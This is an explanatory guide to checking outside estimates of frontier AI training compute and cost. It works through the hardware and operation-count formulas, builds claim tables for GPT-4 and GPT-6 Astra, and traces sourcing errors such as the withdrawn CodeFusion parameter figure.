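# How to check the evidence behind estimates of frontier AI training compute and cost

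## What estimates of frontier training runs are made of

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Compute and cost are the usual measures of an AI project's size. Researchers use compute to follow trends, and some laws use it to identify which models need supervision. Companies that build frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, rarely publish their training compute, so most available figures are outside estimates. Estimators take the few facts a company has released, fill the gaps with guesses, and multiply the values together. Because the result is a single very large number, a careful estimate can look the same as a careless one.

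### A training run and its units

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it outputs for a given text. During pre-training, traditionally the largest stage, software feeds the model an enormous amount of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. A training run is one such process from start to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reports that a run usually takes two to four months for the largest models. In post-training, which follows, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. The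 final training run is the run or runs that produced the released model, excluding experiments and failed attempts.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which can halve the total. In *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI counts them as two, in line with how chip makers state speeds.

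Most training runs use graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so 1,000 GPUs running for a day make 24,000 GPU-hours. A chip's speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits (binary digits) it uses for each number. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16 bits (the FP16 and BF16 formats) and about double that with 8 bits (FP8). An analyst who confuses 16-bit with 8-bit formats will get the peak speed wrong by a factor of about 2.

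In real training, chips run well below the peak FLOP/s on their data sheets, because they wait for data from memory or other chips and some steps cannot start until others finish. Utilization is the share of peak FLOP/s that training achieves. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50 percent, and Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent.

The amount of compute that post-training adds varies enormously. Erben and colleagues calculate that Tülu 405B, whose developer AllenAI published its methods, used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for training on pairs of better and worse answers, roughly an 80,000th of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that went into the original model. But post-training for reasoning models, which teaches them to work through a problem at length before answering, had grown so fast that tripling it would soon nearly triple the entire compute budget, according to Epoch AI's *Why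 GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. An estimate for a recent model is hard to interpret unless its author states which stages it counts. Epoch AI's database has one field for training compute, which includes pre-training and any earlier model used as a component, and a separate field for fine-tuning.

### Two formulas for training compute

An analyst who knows the size of the model and the amount of data can count the operations:

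training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, it multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes 4 FLOP, 2 to calculate how the parameter should change and 2 to carry the error back to the preceding layer. Developers sometimes freeze part of a model during training, and a frozen parameter takes 4 FLOP per token instead of 6 because there is no need to calculate its change.

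The calculation counts only "active" parameters because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to process each token. If a model uses an eighth of its parameters per token, entering the total makes the compute estimate eight times too high.

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient test because Meta published the details. It has 405 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation that Erben and colleagues cite gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. The two figures differ by 6 to 7 percent, mostly because the formula leaves out computation that grows with the length of the texts.

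The formula is much less accurate when a model generates its own training data. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it. Counting only the training updates would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. Reinforcement learning for language models has a similar structure, since the model has to generate attempts before it can be trained on them.

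The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Epoch AI illustrates the calculation with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI said in 2020 took roughly 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip to train. The V100 reaches 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 16-bit format, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At a utilization of 0.3, the product is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI supplied the chip type and the number of chip-days. Epoch AI assumed the utilization and the number format, reasoning that a large company in 2020 would have used 16 bits. A utilization of 0.5 would raise the estimate to 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

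Which formula is better depends on what the analyst knows and what the estimate is for. Epoch AI prefers counting operations because that doesn't require guessing utilization. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula to regulators. It counts all the computation the chips did, including when the model generates its own training material, and doesn't require a company to reveal its model's design. Where possible, it is best to use both formulas. Across 23 models in Epoch AI's data, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a gap of that size is normal. A factor of 5 suggests that one of the inputs is wrong or that the two calculations cover different stages.

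### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

For many closed models, those whose parameters the developer keeps private, too few inputs are known to use either formula. Epoch AI sometimes estimates the training compute of these models from their scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score and takes the median across benchmarks.

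Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known compute of several models and trying to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-v2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP against a true value of 1.0 × 10²⁴. Developers also keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models will tend to overstate the compute of newer ones, and this bias grows with time. Epoch AI declined to use the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for that reason. Epoch AI also excludes reasoning models, which include most of the frontier models of 2026, because their scores depend partly on how much computation they use while answering.

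Compute estimates derived from benchmark scores also don't belong in studies of how compute affects benchmark performance. Because the compute figures were calculated from the scores, these models will lie near the fitted curve and make the relationship look tighter than the evidence supports. In Epoch AI's table of the largest models, the figures for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus all came from benchmark scores. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each entry so that users can filter out such estimates.

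### Who makes the estimates and who uses them

Epoch AI is the main public source. Its database covers more than 3,000 models and usually gives the reasoning behind each figure. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, is also much quoted, but it is not fully independent of Epoch AI. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) attributes the trend in its title to the 2025 Index. Doubling every five months is growth of about 5.3 times a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of roughly 5 times a year for frontier language models. However, Epoch AI lists the Index among the publications that cite its research, so the two figures may well agree because they come from the same data.

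SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, relies more on industry reporting. Erben and colleagues cite it for the claim that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Individual analysts also publish estimates, often on blogs and forums, with support ranging from a full derivation to a single line.

The estimates matter most to regulators. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Epoch AI found 33 models above that threshold, and another 22 that it thought were below it but could not confidently rule out. Some of the 33 are only just above it. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large used 1.1 × 10²⁵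 FLOP. It derived that figure from the reported cost of training and a cloud provider's prices, so correcting a modest error in the price could bring the estimate below the threshold.

Forecasters extrapolate from the same data. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, counting only models whose compute someone can estimate. Journalists repeat the figures and sometimes produce their own.

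Any company that spends this much on computing keeps careful accounts of it, so developers could settle most of these questions, but they rarely do. Erben and colleagues call reporting training compute unusual, and companies that do report a total often leave out the method. Model designs and dataset sizes are commercially sensitive, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes measurements from pre-training as closely guarded trade secrets.

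### What was public by late 2026

By the end of November 2026, no developer appears to have published a FLOP total for a closed frontier model released that year. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no public estimate for any of the closed 2026 releases in its sample. In September, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs have very probably taken place without leaving enough evidence for Epoch to list them.

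In *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov estimates the size of a 2026 model from the memory and speed of Nvidia's hardware and the power capacity he expects developers to have. He gets about 10 trillion parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active, and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute. He thinks this is "probably Mythos 5", Anthropic's model. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that much compute implies about 170 trillion training tokens, more than ten times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. Anthropic has confirmed none of this, and Nesov warns that the estimates rest on many assumptions.

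Slightly more is public about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, on "~100K+" Grace Blackwell chips, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman on "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs." PC Gamer's own sentence applies Huang's number to server racks, which hold 72 GPUs each, so that reading would make the count 72 times too large. Neither remark gives the length of the run, the number format or the utilization. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a duration of 90 to 120 days but names no source for it. If that duration is right, all the chips ran throughout, each had a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and utilization was between 30 and 50 percent, the total would be 6 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Training in 8-bit format could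 double it. Because only the number and type of chips come from named people, this calculation illustrates the hardware formula but is a poor basis for a database entry.

In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reported the log-perplexity of successive models, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. Microsoft followed with 0.819 for its MAI-2 model, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, while Anthropic had published no equivalent by the end of the month. These figures can't be converted into FLOP, because better algorithms and data also lower log-perplexity, and Pachocki gives no parameter or token counts that would separate their effects from that of more compute.

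Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, for research, training and serving customers combined. Such a total limits how large a training run can be, but it does not show how much of the capacity was used for any one model.

### The order of the checks

Infobae's article also estimates the operating cost of Astra's training at $500 million to $1 billion, using a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. The first step in checking that estimate is to label its parts. The chip count is a sourced statement, because identified people made it and anyone can read what they said. The hourly price is an assumption, a value the analyst supplied. The total is a calculation. The duration has no source, so the checker should treat it as an assumption too, even if it looks like a fact.

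The checker then traces each sourced statement back to the first person with direct knowledge. This has to come before the arithmetic, since a correct sum on a misquoted number is still wrong, as PC Gamer's racks would show. Next comes recalculation. Running 100,000 GPUs for 90 days at $2.50 an hour costs $540 million, and 120 days at $3.50 comes to just over $1 billion, so Infobae's multiplication holds. (Whether GPU rental is the right thing to call the cost is a separate matter.)

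Once the arithmetic is right, the checker can test the assumptions by changing them one at a time. For instance, a run of 45 to 60 days would halve both ends of the range. Finally, the checker records which observations would change the estimate, in which direction, and by roughly how much. For Astra, the most useful would be a statement from OpenAI of the total GPU-hours, which would replace both the chip count and the unsourced duration.

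## Splitting an analysis into claims and labelling each one

geohot (2023), in *A Really Big Computer*, a blog post by the programmer George Hotz, described the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 in two sentences: "GPT-4 was trained on 25k A100s in about 90 days. That's 3e25 FLOPs." (The A100 is the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, and 3e25 is computer notation for 3 × 10²⁵.) This reads like a single fact. In reality it contains several claims that could be wrong independently of each other, plus three that Hotz relied on without writing them down. A checker has to pull all of them apart before checking any.

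### Cutting the text and filling in the table

Two parts of an analysis are separate claims if one could be false while the other stayed true. OpenAI could have used 25,000 chips for 60 days, or 10,000 chips for 90 days, so the chip count and the duration are separate claims. A claim can be left whole if splitting it would not change how anyone checks the result. For instance, the number of chips and their type can share a row if both come from the same source.

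Unstated claims are harder to find because there is no text to split. The most dependable method is to write out the formula the analyst must have used and check whether the post gives a value for every term. The hardware formula needs the number of chips, the time, the peak FLOP/s and the utilization, but the post gives only the first two. Nvidia's specification for the A100 lists a peak of 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 16-bit format, so 25,000 A100s running at full speed for 90 days would perform 6.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The stated total is half of that, which implies a utilization of about 0.5.

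Each claim then gets one row in a claim table and one of the three labels from the Astra example: sourced statement (an identified source makes the claim, and anyone can read it there), assumption (the analyst supplies the value or premise because no source gives it) or calculation (the claim follows from other rows by stated steps that someone else can repeat). Filled in for Hotz's two sentences, the table looks like this:

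| No. | Claim | Label | Source or inputs | Check result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI used 25,000 A100 chips | Assumption | None given | Look for a source | Not stated |
| 2 | The run took about 90 days | Assumption | None given | Look for a source | Not stated |
| 3 | Training used a 16-bit format | Assumption, unstated | None given | Plausible for this chip | Small |
| 4 | An A100 peaks at 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 16-bit format | Sourced statement, left out of the post | Nvidia's specification | Correct | Negligible |
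| 5 | Utilization was about 0.5 | Assumption, unstated | Recovered from row 6 | At the top of the usual range | 0.3 to 0.5 is typical |
| 6 | Training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Calculation | Rows 1 to 5 | Correct if utilization was 0.5 | At least that of rows 1, 2 and 5 |

The row numbers identify the inputs to each calculation, so a checker who corrects one row can see which others need redoing. The labels in rows 1 and 2 are provisional. Hotz may well have had a source for the chip count, but he doesn't name one, and a checker who finds it can change the label.

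The unstated utilization matters because the post later uses the total. From it, geohot calculates that training GPT-4 in a single day would take 2.25 million GPUs, 675 megawatts of power and $2.25 billion of hardware. (Each GPU would have to deliver about 154 × 10¹² FLOP/s, another number the post doesn't state.) If the utilization in row 5 were 0.34, all three results would fall by about 30 percent.

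### Claims that are hard to label

Some sources report an estimate as though it were a known fact. The start-up Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4. Inflection knew its own compute, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's, so unless someone had told Inflection the real number, the percentage rests on an estimate that Inflection did not identify. The checker should therefore enter one row for Inflection's sourced statement and another for GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI multiplies the 40 percent by its own GPT-4 figure and gets 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It doesn't use this result, because Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the older and weaker Inflection-2, and Epoch assumes that the newer model took at least as much. The value Epoch lists, 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is therefore an assumption, and it equals the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

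Calculations often lose their labels when people repeat them. In an Epoch AI article, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) writes of the 90 to 100 days "it took" to train GPT-4, but calls the duration an estimate in the methodology note. The article's main result, that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center can do 23 such runs a month, is calculated from an estimate of GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the result would be 16 runs a month. A precise figure for something outsiders could not count is usually a calculation, even when the author states it as fact.

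Lee also expects another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. "Epoch AI expects 225 runs" is a sourced statement. The forecast itself, which nobody can verify yet, is a calculation if the article gives enough inputs and steps for a reader to reproduce it, and otherwise an assumption. Either way, the uncertainty column should give the date when someone can check the forecast against the outcome.

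Number format is the easiest assumption to overlook because it affects the calculation only through the choice of peak FLOP/s. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported training it for a week on one V100 chip, but they did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's tensor cores, its circuits for matrix multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that this missing information alone could change the compute figure by a factor of 4. Epoch's database has a field for number format, but a language model helps fill it in, with an error rate of 4 percent on a test set of 192 models. Anyone who copies a format from the database should find it in the developer's paper before labelling it a sourced statement.

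Definitions do not fit any of the labels. "Training compute excludes fine-tuning" is a decision about how to use a term, so it belongs above the table. The statement that a particular source uses that definition is a sourced statement. Epoch AI counts whole-number operations as FLOP for some older models, and it gives an 8-bit operation the same weight as a 32-bit one. It also counts a model and its fine-tuned variants once, and its list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP would be longer if it counted them separately. Two analysts who use different definitions can publish different totals without either making a mistake.

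Some values are borrowed from "comparable models", as when Epoch AI fills in utilization that a developer hasn't reported. A borrowed value is an assumption, even though the developers of the comparable models may have published theirs, because no source shows that the model in question resembles them. The row should name the models the value came from so that a reader can judge the resemblance. This assumption often adds little uncertainty to the estimate. If utilization is the only missing input, Epoch AI still puts the estimate in its best confidence class, which allows an error factor of 3, because the usual range of 0.3 to 0.5 is narrow.

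### What a label does not tell the reader

A label describes the kind of support a claim has, and a claim with any of the three labels can be true or false. An accurately quoted rumor is still a sourced statement. For GPT-4, the 16-bit format is an assumption, but it is very probably right because the A100 cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and training entirely in 32 bits would have wasted much of the chip's speed. The chip count is a sourced statement, but it depends on unnamed people, so its label is not a reason to trust it more than the 16-bit assumption.

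What the label does determine is which check comes next: tracing and grading the source, repeating the sum, or trying other values.

Calculations need the most care here, because correct arithmetic makes a result look solid even though it is no better supported than the inputs that matter most to it. In a product such as the hardware formula, a 20 percent error in any one input produces a 20 percent error in the result, so the least certain input sets a minimum for the result's uncertainty. Knowing a chip's peak speed to three digits doesn't make up for a doubtful chip count. In a sum, an error in a small term matters less. Tülu 405B's preference training was such a tiny part of the total that an estimate of it could be wrong by a factor of 100 and barely change the total.

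### Two standards that call for the separation

US intelligence agencies faced this problem before analysts of frontier AI did, and they have a rule about it. The rule grew out of their failure to predict the attacks of September 11, 2001 and their mistaken 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons programs. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) recounts how Congress responded in 2004 with a law that required common standards for analysis. The current version of the rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

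ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain what would follow if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgment. Most hardware-based estimates depend on an assumption about utilization, which also fills an important gap in the information, so Hotz would have had to state it under this directive.

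Information and assumptions correspond closely to the sourced statements and assumptions in a claim table. Judgments are a broader category than calculations, because an analyst can reach a judgment without steps that others could repeat. For example, Epoch AI reasons that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, is larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was almost certainly trained on a larger scale, and probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI enters 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and marks the figure as speculative. That may be a sensible judgment, but a second analyst with the same facts could easily have entered 10²⁶, so a claim table should list the figure as an assumption.

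The directive binds only the intelligence agencies, but *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) summarizes a discussion in which experts said its underlying concepts also apply to private-sector work.

Muehlhauser (2017) sets a less formal standard in guidance on "reasoning transparency" written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He asks writers to indicate how confident they are in each major claim and what support they think they have for it. He lists more than a dozen kinds of support instead of sorting claims into three classes. They include careful examination of a study, a quick skim of one, expert opinion that the writer can't easily assess, and a vague impression from conversations. These distinctions are useful in the "source or inputs" column, especially for assumptions. "Typical of five models from the same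 year" and "a guess" would both be labelled "assumption", but a reader should treat them very differently.

Muehlhauser applied this to his own guess that a better way of measuring sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million to develop. He told readers that his cost figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be off by an order of magnitude. He also recommends direct quotations, page numbers, published calculations and archived copies of web pages, which save a checker time. He holds up a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which has 125 endnotes, as an extreme model, but he thinks most analyses don't justify that much effort. For a compute estimate, it makes sense to fully document the few rows that could change the total much and to deal briefly with the rest.

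### Whether people apply the standards consistently

Marcoci and colleagues tested whether people applying Directive 203 to the same report reach the same verdict. They recruited 15 raters with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience marking essays, and trained them on a scoring guide that ODNI developed from the directive. Over four days, each rater scored the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. One of the eight criteria was how well the report separated information from assumptions and judgments.

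The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when raters give the same report similar scores. By convention, values below 0.40 are poor. For the total score, the correlation was 0.37 for a single rater, 0.61 for the average of three raters, which counts as good, and 0.90 for the average of all 15. On the individual criteria, agreement between single raters was poor to fair.

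The raters' comments are at least as useful as the scores. One rater complained that the guide "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the author had done it badly. Van Gelder, who worked in the same research group, explains in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019) how this can happen. Working out what an author has assumed is hard, so a tired rater may just check that the report has labels and give more points for more of them. Claim tables can be misjudged in the same way, because a table with a label in every row can still leave out the utilization, and a reader who only looks for labels will not notice.

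This is indirect evidence about compute estimates. The raters were not intelligence analysts, the problems were artificial, and the raters scored the quality of whole reports rather than labelling claims. Van Gelder points out that outsiders don't know how reliable the method is on real intelligence reports. The remedy also doesn't carry over directly, because labels can't be averaged. Instead, two people could label the same text separately and then discuss every row where they differ. Marcoci and colleagues leave open whether such discussion improves reliability, but the exercise is still worthwhile because a disagreement will often reveal that a row contains two claims.

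### The GPT-4 estimate, row by row

Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It says it derived the figure from the training hardware and duration, and links to a notebook with the details.

OpenAI published neither input. The usual source for both is *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They say they gathered their information "from many sources", but name none of them in the free part of the article. The detailed figures are paywalled but circulate in reposts such as *GPT-4 Tokens*. According to that repost, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at about 32 to 36 percent utilization, for a total of about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

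The leaked figures include utilization, so an analyst who enters 0.34 doesn't have to borrow it from comparable models. But the leaked utilization may not have been measured, because it can be calculated from the other leaked figures. Running 25,000 A100s at peak speed would give 6.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days and 6.74 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. Dividing the leaked compute total by these gives 35 and 32 percent, almost exactly the leaked range.

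The match gets closer with two other numbers from the same leak, which the website LifeArchitect reproduces on its page *GPT-4*: about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens. Counting operations gives 6 × 280 × 10⁹ × 13 × 10¹² = 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing this by the same two peak totals gives 36 and 32 percent. It looks very much as if somebody calculated the total from the parameters and tokens, then derived the utilization from it. The repost's explanation for the low utilization, that failures kept forcing OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model, fits this. Time lost to crashes lowers a figure calculated over the whole run, but would not normally affect a measurement taken while the chips were working.

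This is an inference, and a well-informed insider could have supplied all the numbers separately. But if it is right, the hardware formula and the operation count are not independent checks on each other. Their agreement to within 1 percent here is suspicious, because a gap of a factor of 1.4 would be normal.

The full table for the estimate is as follows:

| No. | Claim | Label | Source or inputs | Check result | Uncertainty |
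|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s | Sourced statement | Leaked figures, secondhand | OpenAI has not confirmed it | Unknown; unnamed sources |
| 2 | The run took 90 to 100 days | Sourced statement | Leaked figures, secondhand | OpenAI has not confirmed it | 5 percent either way, if the leak is right |
| 3 | Training used a 16-bit format | Assumption | Usual practice on A100s | Fits rows 4 and 5 | Small |
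| 4 | Peak speed is 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip | Sourced statement | Nvidia's specification | Correct | Negligible |
| 5 | Utilization was 32 to 36 percent | Sourced statement | Leaked figures, secondhand | Probably worked out from a total | 30 to 50 percent if nobody measured it |
| 6 | Training took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Calculation | Rows 1 to 5 | Arithmetic correct | At least that of rows 1, 2 and 5 |

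Row 6 uses the middle of each range:

25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A checker who doesn't trust row 5 can replace it with Epoch AI's typical range of 30 to 50 percent, which gives 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁵. Hotz's 3 × 10²⁵ is inside that range, so the difference between his figure and Epoch AI's is mostly due to utilization. *GPT-4* gives the duration some support. It dates the start of training to May 2022 and the end to August, which is compatible with 90 to 100 days, but also with anything from about 60 to 120. The same page gives its own estimate of 16 trillion tokens of training data, which would raise the operation count to 2.7 × 10²⁵.

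*GPT-4 Tokens* also claims that about 8,192 H100s could repeat the pre-training in about 55 days, but the repost doesn't specify the number format. The claim requires a utilization of about 55 percent at the H100's 16-bit peak, which is high, or about 28 percent at its 8-bit peak. The comparison suggests that the leaked total covers only pre-training, and anyone who uses the estimate should say so.

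The result in row 6 is about 4 percent above Epoch AI's figure. With 25,000 chips running for 95 days, Epoch AI's total corresponds to a utilization of 33 percent, which is within the leaked range. Epoch AI may still have used other inputs, since different values can give the same product. A checker who wants to rely on its figure should copy the inputs from the notebook into the table and compare them row by row.

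Epoch AI gives inconsistent labels to its GPT-4 estimate. It labels the estimate "low-precision", a step above "speculative", in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. But its guide to the database uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the hardware and duration come from secondhand reporting. The guide defines "speculative" as a 90 percent chance that the true value lies within a factor of 31 of the estimate. For GPT-4, that range would be 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper end is more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and 25,000 A100s running at peak speed would need over two and a half years to reach it.

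A factor of 31 may suit speculative estimates as a group, but it is far too wide for this one, which is better described as "low-precision". The leaked figures could be wrong by a good deal without changing the conclusion that GPT-4 exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold regulators care about. With the other inputs unchanged, GPT-4 would fall below that threshold only if OpenAI had used fewer than about 11,500 chips.

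## Tracing and grading the sources

As the GPT-4 table showed, a sourced statement can rest on anything from a chip maker's specification to unnamed people. To tell these apart, a checker has to find the origin, which is the first party in the chain of citations that had, or claimed to have, direct knowledge. The next step is to decide how far to trust that party.

### Following one statement back

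The steps are the same for every sourced statement in a claim table:

1. Open the page the analyst cites, not a summary of it, and save an archived copy.
2. Find the passage. If the analyst gave no page number, search for the figure in each form it might take ("20B", "20 billion").
3. Compare the number, the unit, the date and the scope. Scope includes which version of the model the figure describes, which training stages it counts, and whether it refers to total or active parameters.
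4. Look at what the passage itself cites, open that, and repeat until the trail reaches the origin or stops.
5. Ask how the origin could know, and what it gains if people believe the claim.
6. Search for a later correction, withdrawal or denial, both of the origin and of the pages in between.

The checker often can't trace a value to anyone with direct knowledge of it. In that case, they should write "origin not found" in the row and treat the value as an assumption.

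Steps 3 and 4 can be enough to disqualify a source. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (2026) has a table that lists the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4o models as unknown, and a note that nobody has made reliable estimates. One of its charts still uses the "best estimations", for which the note cites four web pages. Two are about the size of GPT-4, a different model. Another is a Reddit thread where someone argues that GPT-4o mini "probably" has around 8 billion active parameters. Someone who copied a value from the chart could cite an academic paper for it, but the evidence would be no better than those web pages.

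### CodeFusion: a press figure that looked like inside knowledge

In October 2023, *CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) presented a small model that generates computer code. One table compared its parameter count with those of nine other systems and listed ChatGPT, under its technical name gpt-3.5-turbo, at 20 billion. OpenAI had not published that number, but all six authors worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, so readers could easily assume they knew it. A commenter on the paper's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, wrote that "according to this paper, gpt3.5 has 20B parameters."

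The table gives no source for the figure and does not mark it as an estimate. The figure is in the same column as sizes that developers had published, such as 175 billion for GPT-3. Elsewhere, the paper cites OpenAI next to ChatGPT's name, but that citation identifies the model and doesn't support the size. A checker who stopped at step 4 would not have known where the number came from.

Step 6 settles the matter, because the authors withdrew the paper on October 30, four days after posting it. They explained in the withdrawal notice that the parameter count was conjecture from a press article, that they had left out the citation, and that they "do not have direct knowledge or verification of this information." The article, which Forbes published in February 2023, contrasts ChatGPT's 20 billion parameters with GPT-3's 175 billion in a sentence that cites no source. It appeared before OpenAI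 released gpt-3.5-turbo to developers, so Forbes could not have been describing the version to which the paper attached the number. The withdrawal notice is on the preprint server's listing page but not in the paper itself, which is a good reason to open the listing as well as the PDF.

The withdrawal shows that the paper adds nothing to whatever support the Forbes article had, but it doesn't prove that 20 billion is wrong. Some people took the withdrawal as confirmation instead. Thompson (2024), who runs the website LifeArchitect, describes the number as "revealed" in a paper that Microsoft published and quickly withdrew, and that wording was still on his page in June 2026. The suspicion is understandable, since Microsoft would also have wanted to withdraw a real leak, but a sourcing mistake would lead to a withdrawal too, so the withdrawal doesn't show which one happened. The Forbes article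 is better evidence on that question, because it had printed the same number eight months earlier. If the paper was a leak, the authors' explanation was false, and something else must account for the match with Forbes.

The number remained in use after the paper was withdrawn. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) lists gpt-3.5-turbo at about 20 billion parameters and correctly marks the figure as an estimate. But the version it lists is dated January 2024, eleven months after the Forbes article. With the number of training tokens unchanged, using 20 billion parameters instead of 175 billion divides the estimated operation count by almost nine.

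### MEDEC: estimates repeated as disclosures

Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) were much more careful in *MEDEC*, and readers still misreported them. The paper, by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington, tests whether language models can find and correct errors in clinical notes. For context, it lists sizes for several closed models, including about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, 8 billion for GPT-4o mini, 300 billion for o1-preview (OpenAI's first reasoning model) and 175 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each figure has a "~" in front of it, and just below the list the authors explain that the estimates come from public articles and that they "cannot vouch for their accuracy."

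*Bluesky Thread* (2025) presented the same list as "previously unknown model sizes" and suggested that it was "an incidental information leak," although the description of the attached image includes the disclaimer. The thread also dropped all but one of the "~" signs and changed "ChatGPT" to "GPT3.5-turbo". A reader could have corrected all of this in a minute by opening the paper and reading the paragraph under the list.

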